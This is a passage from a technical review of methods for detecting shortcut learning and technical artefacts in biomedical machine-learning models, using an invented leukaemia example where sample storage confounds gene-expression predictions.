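Statisticians had been developing related methods independently, and they often call feature metadata "co-data". *Feature-weighted elastic net* (Tay, Aghaeepour and colleagues, 2020) starts from a linear model that penalises large weights. The method gives each feature a score, a weighted sum of its metadata, and makes the penalty on feature j proportional to e^(−scoreⱼ). If one gene's score is 1 higher than another's, its penalty is 37% as large, so the model uses it more readily. The method learns from the data how much each kind of metadata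 counts, and a developer can read these numbers directly. In predicting pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, its cross-validated AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the lasso.

Other methods extend this approach to more flexible models. *Informative co-data learning for high-dimensional Horseshoe regression* (2023) uses several kinds of co-data at once in a Bayesian regression. Goedhart, Klausch and Janssen (2023), in *Co-data Learning for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, let metadata influence which features a set of decision trees is likely to use, and this improved predictions for patients with a type of lymphoma. *Enabling tabular deep learning when d≫n with an auxiliary knowledge graph* (2023) is closer to DAPr because it uses two neural networks. One takes each feature's place in a graph of biological knowledge and computes the feature's weights in the first layer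 of the other.

All these methods use metadata to train a model, which can worsen the errors that debugging is meant to find. DAPr lacks technical metadata. Adding some, such as each gene's sensitivity to RNA degradation, would let the second-order explanation reveal that f relies on degradation. But if storage time is correlated with the label, degradation genes will help f to predict, and g will learn that sensitivity to degradation goes with importance. The penalty will then push f to rely on those genes even more. Tay's method would lower the penalty on them, with a similar result.

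### Language models as a source of metadata

Collecting facts about thousands of genes takes a lot of work, and language models can now do some of it. *LLM-Select* (Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar, 2024) gave models such as GPT-4 only the feature names and a task description, and asked how important each feature would be. The features selected this way predicted about as well as those chosen by methods that use the training data, such as the lasso.

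Newer work uses such answers as a starting point that the data can override. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), a language model ranks features on a short scale, and a statistical model converts each rank into a starting probability that the feature should be included. If asked for the probabilities directly, the language model would have to guess how many features matter as well as which ones.

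Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, use a language model's relevance score vⱼ to set the penalty on each feature:

penaltyⱼ = (vⱼ + ε)^(−α)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. With α = 1, a gene with a relevance of 0.5 gets about a fifth of the penalty of a gene with 0.1. With α = 0, all penalties are equal, so the language model has no influence. The method trains models with several values of α and combines them according to how well they predict patients left out of training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the combined model is no worse than the best mixture of the candidate models, apart from a statistical error that shrinks as the data grow. Since the candidates include models with α = 0, poor relevance scores should do little harm.

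This guarantee applies to new patients from the same source as the training data, so it does not protect against an artefact that all those data share. If a language model's score happened to favour storage-sensitive genes, it would pass the check, and the method would give it more influence.

The language model's knowledge also helps more on some tasks than on others. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, had language models select features for six data sets, on subjects such as house prices and Parkinson's disease. They gave the models real feature names, anonymous labels, or names shuffled between features, and kept the number of selected features the same. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, real names raised R² by 0.20 over anonymous labels when the outcome was a number, but raised AUC by only 0.02 when it was a category. Statistical methods generally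 did better than the small models. Their average AUCs on the classification tasks were 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.82 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.88 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. None of the data sets concerned genes, and the language models were well behind the best of 2026.

A better language model would not necessarily be better at exposing artefacts. A model that draws on the published literature would probably rate FLT3 as highly relevant to leukaemia whether the network had learned to detect the disease or the use of Ficoll. Developers could instead ask the language model which genes are sensitive to storage or to a certain sequencing kit. The answers would be technical metadata, and developers could check a sample of them against laboratory measurements.

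### Regressing a finished model's attributions on metadata

For debugging, it is better to leave the finished model alone. The developer calculates each gene's global importance āⱼ once, then fits a regression that includes both biological and technical metadata:

āⱼ = b₀ + b₁ × hubnessⱼ + b₂ × mutationⱼ + c₁ × GC contentⱼ + c₂ × lengthⱼ + c₃ × degradationⱼ + errorⱼ

If c₃ is clearly above zero, genes that are sensitive to degradation tend to have higher importance in the model than other genes with the same hubness, mutation frequency, GC content and length. The regression can't influence the model, so training has not built in any agreement between them. A low R² would mean that the metadata leave much of the importance unexplained. If a new suspicion arises, the developer can add another fact to the regression without retraining the model. Even a hospital that has bought a model could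 run the regression if the software lets it calculate attributions.

Some technical metadata are easy to obtain, and others come from experiments that laboratories have already done.

| Fact about the gene | Where it comes from | Problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| GC content, the share of the letters G and C in its sequence | Human reference genome | Differences between sequencing runs |
| Length | Human reference genome | Differences in how laboratories prepare or normalise samples |
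| Change in activity after 48 hours on a bench | Stored blood from healthy volunteers | Delays before processing |
| Difference between Ficoll and red-cell bursting | Patients' samples split in half | Different ways of isolating white cells |

In the invented example, this regression would detect what the list of top genes did not show. The degradation genes contribute an average of 0.01 each to a patient's score, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If they vary independently, the average over all 400 has a standard error of 0.0005, so it is 20 standard errors above zero in a single patient. Global importance ignores the direction of each contribution, so the contrast is smaller. The degradation genes would average about 0.012, compared with 0.008 for unrelated genes from random variation alone. Real genes do not vary independently, so the true uncertainty would be larger than this calculation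 gives.

The result still depends on the baseline. If every patient's blood had waited equally long, c₃ would be close to zero with the average patient as the baseline, so the baseline would have to be the healthy samples that had not waited.

A positive c₃ is a reason to investigate, not proof of an error. As with a single gene's score, the model may be using the genes as suppressors, or the genes may also respond to the disease. Technical facts can also be related to importance in a sound model. Long genes, for instance, produce more reads, so their measurements are more precise, and a sound model may rely on them more. A developer who has the training data could fit the same regression to a model trained only on promptly processed samples and see whether the coefficient shrinks. But the attributions would be less stable with fewer samples, and that alone might change the coefficient.

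If storage has turned the degradation genes into hubs, hubness is correlated with sensitivity to degradation, and the regression could attribute part of the artefact to hubness. Correlated facts about genes thus cause the same problem as correlated genes. The developer could fit the technical metadata first and then see what hubness adds, or calculate hubness from samples that a single laboratory processed together.

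The regression also works only if someone thought to include the right fact. A bad batch of a chemical might alter several hundred genes that have nothing else in common, and no metadata column would identify them until a laboratory had measured the batch's effect.

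## Looking for patterns across many attributions

Regressing attributions on gene metadata reveals the storage artefact because it compares groups of genes rather than individual genes. Combining attributions across pathways, stretches of DNA or groups of patients can also reveal errors too faint to see in a single score, but it can turn random variation or an uncorrected bias into a convincing pattern.

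### Why 400 weak signals can add up to a strong one

In the invented model with 10,000 genes, each of the 400 degradation genes adds an average of 0.01 to a patient's score, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An average degradation gene is therefore only 1 standard deviation from zero, and about 3,000 of the unrelated genes are at least that far from zero by chance.

The average of all 400 is much more precise. Its standard error is:

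standard error = s × √[(1 + (n − 1)r) / n]

Here s is the standard deviation for one gene, n is the number of genes, and r is the average correlation between pairs of genes. If r is 0.05, the part under the root is (1 + 399 × 0.05) / 400, or about 0.052. Its square root is 0.229, which gives a standard error of 0.0023. The average contribution of 0.01 is 4.4 times the standard error.

| Average correlation | Standard error of the average | Distance from zero, in standard errors | Equivalent number of independent genes |
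|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.0045 | 2.2 | 5 |

Grouping the genes helps in every row, but even a weak correlation removes most of the gain. At a correlation of 0.2, the distance stays below 2.24 standard errors however many genes the developer adds.

Ignoring the correlation also causes false positives. Suppose a sound model does not use storage, and the true average contribution of these 400 genes is zero. If their correlation is 0.2, a test that treats them as independent uses a standard error nine times too small. Its result would be significant at the 5% level about 83% of the time. At a correlation of 0.05, the rate would still be 67%.

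The solution is to treat each patient, rather than each gene, as an independent observation. The developer averages the 400 attributions within each patient and measures how much that average varies between patients. With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error falls to 0.00045, and the artefact is again about 22 standard errors from zero. This works only if the patients are independent, which they may not be if a laboratory processed their samples in a few large batches.

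### A precedent from statistical genetics

A strong total can come from an artefact or from many small, genuine effects, and the total alone is not enough to tell which. Geneticists have faced this problem in genome-wide association studies, which test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants, one at a time, for a link with a trait such as height. Each test gives a χ² statistic, which averages 1 if the variant has no link with the trait. In large studies, the average across variants is often well above 1. This may be because the trait depends on thousands of variants, or because people of different ancestry differ both in their variants and, for other reasons, in height.

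In 2015, Brendan Bulik-Sullivan and colleagues published a way to tell these explanations apart, called LD score regression. LD stands for linkage disequilibrium, the tendency of nearby variants to occur together because people inherit DNA in long pieces. A variant's LD score, ℓⱼ, is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. The expected statistic for variant j is:

E[χ²ⱼ] = (N × h² / M) × ℓⱼ + N × a + 1

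*N* is the number of people, *M* is the number of variants, *h*² is the share of trait variation that the variants explain, and *a* measures confounding.

In a study of 100,000 people and a million variants with h² = 0.5, the first term is 0.05 × ℓⱼ. Without confounding, a variant with an LD score of 20 would have an expected χ² of 2, and one with a score of 100 would have 6. The second variant has more correlated neighbours, so it is more likely to be correlated with one that affects the trait. Differences in ancestry raise the statistic by about the same amount whatever the LD score. If N × a is 0.5, the expected values become 2.5 and 6.5. A line fitted to many variants would then have the same slope but an intercept of 1.5 instead of 1.

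The intercept can therefore reveal confounding that no single variant shows. It is less reliable if the variants with high LD scores also differ most between populations, because some of the confounding then affects the slope.

Studies of height also show how adding up small effects can mislead. Several research groups had combined the estimated effects of many variants and concluded that natural selection had made northern Europeans genetically taller than southern Europeans. Their estimates came from GIANT, a consortium that pooled many separate studies and corrected for ancestry. In 2019, two teams, led by Mashaal Sohail and Jeremy Berg, repeated the analysis with estimates from UK Biobank, whose participants were more alike, and the evidence for selection mostly disappeared.

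Some ancestry differences remained in GIANT's estimates. The error in each variant's estimate was tiny, but the errors tended to point in the same direction, so they accumulated when researchers added up the variants. The apparent evidence for selection grew stronger as researchers included variants with weaker links to height.

LD score regression works because genuine effects and confounding relate differently to a known property of the variants. Gene expression has no obvious equivalent. Hubness would not work, because storage itself can turn the degradation genes into hubs. Measured sensitivity to storage is a better choice because it comes from a separate experiment.

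### Testing known sets of genes

Biologists usually summarise a long list of genes with gene-set enrichment. They take the genes with the largest attributions and test whether genes from a known set, such as those for fat metabolism, appear among them more often than expected by chance. The sets come from databases such as Gene Ontology and Reactome.

In the invented model, about 25 of the top 100 genes are degradation genes, whereas a random list of 100 would contain about 4. If the genes varied independently, the chance of a random list containing 25 or more would be less than one in 100 billion. An enrichment test could therefore detect the artefact in a list that looks ordinary to a reader, but only if the database contained a set of degradation genes. The standard databases mostly describe biology, so the developer might have to build this set from measurements of stored blood.

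Testing the wrong gene sets can make the artefact harder to see. A pathway of 100 genes would include about 4 degradation genes by chance. Together they would add 0.04 to the pathway's total, which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. The artefact would shift the total by only 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a single degradation gene. A pathway containing five of the disease genes would stand out by about 5 standard deviations, so the results would suggest that the model had learned the biology of the disease.

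Databases also favour well-studied genes, which may belong to dozens of sets, while an unstudied gene may belong to none. A few well-studied genes near the top of a list can therefore make several overlapping sets significant at once, while less familiar genes hardly affect the result. When Bensmail varied the penalty on a tumour classifier, four genes typical of the strong penalty ranked in the top 50 under that penalty in all 100 divisions of the patients. One of the four is a pseudogene, a disabled copy of another gene, and a second is a sequence with no known function.

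The result also depends on which genes the test uses for comparison. Bensmail's models used the 1,000 most variable genes, which were enriched for 184 database terms before any model was trained. For instance, 110 of the genes belonged to the immunoglobulin complex, a group of antibody genes. If the test compared them with the whole genome, even genes picked at random from the 1,000 could seem to show that a model relied on the immune system. Bensmail therefore compared each model's top genes only with the other genes available to it.

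With that comparison, the reproducible differences between genes did not lead to reproducible differences between pathways. Bensmail tested 200 lists, one for each end of the penalty range in each division, and found only one significant term among them. To check whether the test could have found more, Bensmail planted sets of related genes in the lists. The test easily detected a set of 30 genes but missed a set of 8.

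A second test used the attributions of all 1,000 genes instead of only the top 50. Of its 746 gene sets, the one that most often distinguished the two ends of the penalty range did so in 35 of 100 divisions. Even that count may be too high, because the test ignored the correlations between genes. A developer therefore can't conclude from similar pathway results that two models use the same genes, or that neither relies on a small artefact.

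### Networks built around pathways

Some developers put the gene sets into the model itself. In an ordinary network, every gene can influence every unit in the first hidden layer. In a pathway network, each unit represents one pathway and receives input only from that pathway's genes:

hₖ = g(Σ wⱼₖ xⱼ), summed over the genes j in pathway k

Here xⱼ is the measurement for gene j, wⱼₖ is a learned weight, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. An attribution for hₖ summarises the whole pathway. In 2021, Haitham Elmarakeby and colleagues published P-NET, which used this design to distinguish primary prostate cancers from advanced, treatment-resistant ones based on patients' mutations and gene copy numbers. P-NET ranked the gene MDM4 highly, and laboratory experiments supported a role for that gene in resistance.

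The pathway scores can depend on the network's design as well as on the patients. In 2023, Wolfgang Esser-Skala and Nikolaus Fortelny retrained P-NET repeatedly and found that the importance of its units varied between runs and was biased by how the units were connected. For example, a unit can seem important because researchers have studied its genes closely and so found more connections for it.

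A more direct test is to assign genes to units at random, keeping the number of connections the same, and then retrain the network. Isabella Caranzano and colleagues compared 15 published models with randomised versions in 2025. The randomised versions generally performed as well as the originals, and three performed better. The researchers suggest that pathway networks benefit from having fewer connections rather than from having the right ones. The randomised models could still identify genes relevant to the disease.

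A network's high accuracy is not evidence that its pathways are the right explanation. Similarly, a gene set's ability to predict breast cancer survival was weak evidence for the biology behind the set. A pathway score is more informative if it clearly exceeds the scores of random gene sets with the same size and similar correlations between genes.

Even a network that passed this test would have no unit for blood storage, just as DAPr's metadata had no entry for it. The network could still use the degradation genes, but their contributions would appear under the names of biological pathways.

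### Recurring patterns in DNA sequences

Searching for patterns has worked especially well in models that take a DNA sequence as input. Each letter of the sequence (A, C, G or T) gets an attribution. The attribution for the 500th letter means little by itself, and the 500th letter of another sequence may have a different role. But proteins that control genes tend to bind to short, recurring patterns of letters, called motifs. If a network has learned a motif, high attributions should appear wherever the motif occurs.

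The program TF-MoDISco searches for such patterns. It picks out short stretches of sequence with high attributions, groups similar ones, and aligns and averages each group to produce a motif. If a motif occurs 1,000 times and the noise in each copy is independent, averaging reduces the noise about 32-fold.

The *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) reports that results improve if the program also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate how important each of the other three letters would have been at the same position. If a protein binds equally well with A or G at one position, two copies of the motif could have different letters there, but their hypothetical scores would show that the network responds to either letter.

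These motifs helped expose a technical error in models of chromatin, the packaged form of DNA in cells. To find which parts of the DNA are open to proteins, laboratories add an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA and then count the cuts. The ATAC-seq method uses the enzyme Tn5, and DNase-seq uses DNase-I. Both enzymes cut some sequences more readily than others, so a network that predicts the cuts can learn this bias along with the biology.

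*ChromBPNet* describes models that separate the two. Its developers inserted the enzymes' preferred motifs into random DNA sequences and averaged the predictions of a model trained to capture enzyme bias. The motifs alone produced a distinct pattern of predicted cuts. The effect was orders of magnitude stronger for Tn5 than for DNase-I.

ChromBPNet's training has two stages, which *DNA-aware evaluation and debiasing of sequence-to-function models* explains in detail. First, a small network learns from closed regions that have fewer cuts than 99% of open regions. Little else affects where the cuts fall in these regions, so the network mainly learns the enzyme's preferences. The developers then freeze this network and train a larger one alongside it on the full task, adding the two networks' scores for where the cuts will fall. Because the small network already accounts for the enzyme's preferences,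 the combined prediction would improve little if the larger one learned them too.

This correction could remove real biological signal if the small network also learned the motifs of proteins that control genes. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* describes checking for this before using one such network to train 1,015 models, five for each of 203 cell types. The check confirmed that the network had learned Tn5 motifs but not the motifs of those proteins.

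Tn5 bias was an unusually favourable case because the artefact was a short, recurring sequence with a known cause, and closed DNA provided examples in which it was nearly the only signal. A comparable control for the leukaemia model would be healthy blood stored for different lengths of time. An error related to a broad property, such as a sequence's overall share of G and C, might never form a motif.

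Researchers also have to decide what an unfamiliar motif means. For its experimental data, *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) compares discovered motifs with a database of known ones and treats a match as relevant if the published literature supports it. It also counts duplicates and extra motifs that match nothing relevant. An extra motif could be an artefact of the experiment or a real pattern that nobody has described yet.

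Enzymes are only one source of technical differences. In *Metadata-guided Feature Disentanglement for Functional Genomics*, Rakowski, Monti and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 2,106 sets of experimental results. They let half of its internal features use only biological facts about each experiment, such as the tissue, and the other half only technical facts, such as the year and the laboratory. They used each half to predict enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, in a separate data set. The average AUC was 0.67 for the biological half and 0.66 for the technical half.

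Rakowski and colleagues found this worrying because it suggests that similar models may rely on artefacts. But at that stage nothing prevented the technical half from learning biology too. When they added a mild penalty for overlap between the halves, the AUC rose to 0.68 for the biological half and fell to 0.62 for the technical half. The separation was still incomplete. Attributions averaged over 4,457 sequences showed that features for the type of experiment also responded near the binding motif of CTCF, a protein found in all cell types.

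### Grouping explanations to find unusual cases

Instead of combining features, a developer can look for patients or images with similar explanations. Sebastian Lapuschkin's team introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, for this purpose in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). The method has four steps:

1. Make a heat map for every image in one class, often at reduced resolution.
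2. Calculate the similarity between each pair of heat maps, for example as sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²). Here ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ is the distance between heat maps i and j, and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Treat the similarities as links in a network and use its eigenvectors to give each image a few coordinates, so that strongly linked images lie close together.
4. Look for clusters and inspect the images in each one.

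Heat maps can reveal groups that are harder to see in the images. For a network playing the computer game Video Pinball, SpRAy separated phases of play more clearly with heat maps than with screen images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy to larger data sets by plotting the coordinates from the third step in two dimensions for people to inspect. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans to study a shortcut that arises when software removes the skull from the image.

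SpRAy works best when an artefact always appears in the same place. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. Clustering the heat maps revealed images with a black circle from a microscope but missed a group of images containing a ruler, whose heat maps were scattered throughout the plot. When the researchers clustered attributions for the network's internal features, which depend less on position, the images with rulers also formed a cluster.

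Common errors can be harder to find than rare ones. Pahde and colleagues looked for internal features that behaved unusually, but a timestamp added to images of the gut and noise added to heart recordings did not clearly stand out. They recommend looking for the model's typical strategies as well as its unusual ones. In the invented example, every patient's blood had been stored for the same length of time, so storage would not divide the patients into clusters. If only half the samples had been stored, two clusters might appear.

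Delzer and Bender (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For four image tasks, they built sets of 1,000 images in which a confounder was strongly related to the label. In one version, only 10 images in each class broke the pattern. In the other, 10 images in one class broke it, and the other class was evenly split on the confounder. They used SpRAy to sort the images by the confounder and checked how many images in each group had the correct label.

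| Task | Confounder | Accuracy, rare images in both classes | Accuracy, rare images in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% | 98% to 100% |
| Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark | 20% to 99% | No usable labels |
| Is the person blond? | The person's sex | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour difference between two hospitals | 73% to 100%, for one class only | 65% to 100% |

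The 20% refers to a group of 30 images that SpRAy classed as rare exceptions, though only 6 of them were rare exceptions. On a fifth task, which used microscope images of ovarian follicles with a naturally occurring confounder, accuracy ranged from 63% to 96% across the groups.

Even these results needed a lot of human input. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender usually tried many settings and then drew the clusters by hand. They also knew which confounder they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results.

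In the cancer images, SpRAy sometimes grouped images by a black bar instead of the hospitals' colours. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so it may have been a second artefact. In the hair-colour task, the clusters often followed the background colour. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour. A cluster alone can't show that they did, because heat maps can highlight a watermark that a network has not learned to use.

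The same approach can work with tables of data. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2018) built *SUBPLEX*, a visual tool that groups individual explanations, partly to help developers debug models. With gene attributions, a developer could compare each cluster with sample metadata such as the hospital, processing date and storage time. A cluster made up almost entirely of one courier's deliveries would be a much better clue than a list of the cluster's top genes. But it could also reflect a real difference in the patients at the hospitals that use that courier.

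### From a suspicious cluster to a correction

Pahde and colleagues use such clusters as the first step of a framework called Reveal2Revise. Its four steps are to find a possible error, represent it inside the network, correct the model, and test it again. To represent a ruler, for instance, the developer trains a simple classifier to separate the network's internal features for images with and without rulers. This gives a direction, h, in the space of those features. Each new image then gets a score:

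s = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of internal features for image x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. People inspect the high-scoring images, correct the labels and recalculate the direction. Pahde and colleagues displayed high-scoring images from the unlabelled group in both the ruler data and a set of chest X-rays with pacemakers. These contained the artefact, which people had missed when they first labelled the images.

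The corrections reduced the models' reliance on the artefacts but did not always remove it. After one correction, the melanoma model was 87% accurate on clean images but only 60% accurate when the researchers added the black circle to images from every class. For the gut images with timestamps, accuracy fell much less, from 97% to 92%.

### Comparing explanations across three models

A developer who already suspects a particular attribute can test for it without looking for clusters. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that compares three models. The first is the model being examined. The second does the same task but is trained on data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced between the classes. The third predicts the attribute itself, such as the patient's sex.

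OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by average attribution. The median rank of each region over all test images gives one profile per model. The method then calculates a partial correlation:

ρ = correlation(e₁, e₃)

Here e₁ is the part of the first model's profile that the balanced model's profile can't predict, and e₃ is the corresponding part for the model of the attribute. A high value means the first model differs from the balanced one by giving more importance to regions that help predict the attribute.

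Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models that predict hair colour, fluid around the lungs and Alzheimer's disease, after making each label strongly related to sex in the training data. In the hair-colour data, 9,950 of the 10,000 training images showed blond women or non-blond men. The partial correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the three tasks. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the chest X-rays and became negative for hair colour.

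A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can recover the attribute from the model's internal features. For one type of network trained on the chest X-rays, the classifier recovered the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.92 when the training data were biased and 0.91 when they were balanced. The test therefore showed little about whether the model relied on sex.

OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. The researchers used this to reduce the influence of suspicious regions on a model's predictions. For one hair-colour model, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same map left it at 21% on average. For the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with another. Signs of sex may be spread across much of a chest X-ray, and fluid does not always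 appear in the same place.

OSCAR's p-values need caution because it calculates them by shuffling regions as if they were independent. One version divides each image into 784 squares, but one network's heat map has only 49 separate values before software enlarges it. Correlations around 0.9 would still be convincing with 49 regions, but weaker ones would be less certain than the test implies.

OSCAR requires images that line up, so that a region shows roughly the same part of the body in each patient. Gene tables meet this requirement because each column refers to the same gene in every sample. A developer could therefore replace the regions with genes and train the third model to predict storage time. The developer would need storage records and enough samples to train a balanced model, and the significance test would again have to allow for correlated genes.

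## Confirming a suspected error and testing the tools themselves

A high average attribution for storage-sensitive genes, or a cluster of patients whose samples came by the same courier, gives a developer reason to suspect that the model treats storage as a sign of disease or drug response, but doesn't prove it. The developer can test the suspicion on the model's predictions, usually with records of how laboratories handled the samples and without knowing what any gene does.

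### Comparing patients with the same hospital process

Suppose a courier delivered the blood of 80 out of 100 patients who responded to a drug, but only 20 out of 100 who didn't. A model that detects only the courier's effect on the blood will be 80% accurate. The developer can pair responders with non-responders whose blood travelled the same way. There are enough patients for 20 pairs with courier delivery and 20 without. The model will be right about 40 of these 80 patients, which is no better than guessing.

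*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. The network's image features identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00) but fractures only moderately well (0.78). A model that used only facts about the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and the urgency of the order, and no image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve it.

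The test data contained 207 X-rays with a fracture. The researchers compared them with several selections of X-rays without one.

| X-rays without a fracture | AUC of the image network |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| One per fracture, at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on all of these and on hospital process | 0.52 |

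The last figure has a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the network had no detectable ability to recognise a fracture once the patients were alike in these respects. Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this. In the preprint, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) add that matching on symptoms also, by chance, evened out the fracture rates of the two main scanners, so some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanners.

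Not all of the lost performance came from errors. A recent fall makes a fracture more likely, and a sound model might use signs of frailty in the image. But a network that is supposed to detect hip fractures in X-rays should also detect them when the patients without fractures are equally old and frail.

Matching doesn't lower every model's performance. Badgeley's team repeated the test on a hip-fracture network that William Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That test was easier to pass because all the patients came from emergency departments and there were fewer variables to match on. Gale's network also zoomed in on the hip joint and used images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The Mount Sinai researchers used images of 299 by 299 because they wanted to compare many models quickly rather than build the best one. We can't tell from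 this comparison which of these differences mattered most.

### Testing whether predictions depend on storage once the label is known

Matching discards many patients, 120 out of 200 in the courier example, whereas a statistical test can use all of them. A correlation between the predictions and storage time would not be enough to confirm the error, because even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with storage time if responders' blood had waited longer.

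Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, therefore tests whether the predictions depend on the confounder among patients with the same label. Let y be the true label, ŷ the prediction and c the suspected confounder. The null hypothesis of his partial confounder test is:

ŷ ⊥ c | y

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". The test has four steps:

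1. Estimate how storage time depends on the label.
2. Shuffle the storage times between patients in a way that preserves this relationship. With a yes-or-no label, this is much like shuffling them separately among responders and non-responders.
3. Calculate R² between the predictions and the real storage times, and again with the shuffled ones.
4. Repeat the shuffle, for example 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an R² at least as high as the real one.

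In Spisak's simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% unless the data were extremely skewed. Partial Spearman correlation, a common alternative, gave too many false alarms when the data departed even slightly from a bell curve or a straight-line relationship.

The chance of detecting a real problem depends on the number of patients. With 1,000 patients, the test detected a confounder at least 94% of the time when it accounted for about 4% of the variation in predictions. With 100 patients, the confounder had to account for about 12% of the variation to be detected 75% to 98% of the time. The 22 test patients in each of Weinberger's splits would be too few to detect anything but a gross error, although a developer could pool the cross-validated predictions for all 217 patients.

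Spisak applied the test to a model that predicts autism from brain scans of 866 people. The imaging centre accounted for 1.9% of the variation in diagnosis but 16.9% of the variation in the model's predictions, and the test found clear bias. He then applied ComBat, a batch-correction method that genomics researchers also use. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.75, yet the test still found bias from the centre (p = 0.009). Another correction, which used regression to remove the centre's effect from each feature, gave the same AUC but left no detectable bias, so AUC alone would not have distinguished the two corrections.

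A model can also pass the partial confounder test when its attributions wrongly suggest confounding. In the earlier suppressor example, the gene that measures only storage gets a large attribution, but the model would pass because its prediction equals the true label whatever the storage time.

Failing the test is harder to interpret. If a model uses a gene that responds to both disease and storage but has no suppressor to correct for storage, storage adds noise to its predictions even when samples from responders and non-responders waited equally long. Such a model may do better at a hospital that processes blood immediately. A model that correctly detects severity will also fail if sicker patients' samples wait longer and the label records only "ill" or "healthy".

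The null hypothesis of Spisak's full confounder test is that the confounder entirely explains the model's predictions. A low p-value is therefore evidence that the model has learned something beyond the confounder, whereas in the partial test it is evidence of bias. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?*, a study of UK Biobank data, used both tests.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

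Some attributes can be both a legitimate clue and a source of error. Older people are more likely to have fluid around the lungs, so a model might reasonably use signs of age, but it might also rely on them too heavily. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) propose training many versions of a model that contain different amounts of information about age, then checking whether the versions that contain more of it are less fair.

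They gave each network a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, a setting determined whether this output made the shared internal features more informative about age or less. With 25 settings and five random starts each, they had 125 networks. To measure how much information about age a network contained, they froze its features and trained a simple model to predict age from them. To measure unfairness, they calculated how much the network's sensitivity and false-positive rate changed with age. If this measure is s, performance changes over Δa years by a factor of about:

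e^(s × Δa)

An s of 0.0384 means a change of about 47% per decade.

The researchers trained networks on three versions of a chest X-ray dataset. Patients with fluid were on average about three years older than those without it in the original version and 11 years older in a biased version, while the third version balanced the ages. The researchers correlated the networks' error in predicting age with their unfairness. Lower error indicates more age information, so a negative correlation means that networks with more age information were less fair.

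| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | −0.67 | less than 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The average AUC was also higher with the biased data than with the original data (0.901 versus 0.882), so the most age-dependent models looked the most accurate.

Knowing that a network contains information about age would not have been enough to confirm the error. Among networks that predicted age about equally well, with an average error of around nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training. A model for skin conditions also encoded age and performed unequally on acne across ages. But reducing its age information did not consistently make it fairer (ρ = −0.18, p = 0.07), although the p-value is close enough to the usual threshold that a weak effect remains possible. Brown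 and colleagues suggest looking for other causes, such as acne that looks different in older patients.

To apply this method to the leukaemia model, researchers could replace age with storage time, and unfairness with the gap in performance between stored and fresh samples. They would need training data with storage records and enough computing power to train dozens of models. The method evaluates a way of training rather than one finished model, and it indicates whether a shortcut is present but not how much harm it does.

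### Changing the input and querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved limits on what SHAP and Integrated Gradients can reveal, recommend deciding exactly what to learn about a model and then running it repeatedly on altered inputs. For example, to find out whether a model responds to storage, a developer can give it the same sample with and without the effects of storage.

Let x be a fresh sample and δ the average change that 48 hours on a bench causes in each gene, measured in healthy volunteers. The effect of storage on the prediction is:

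effect = f(x + δ) − f(x)

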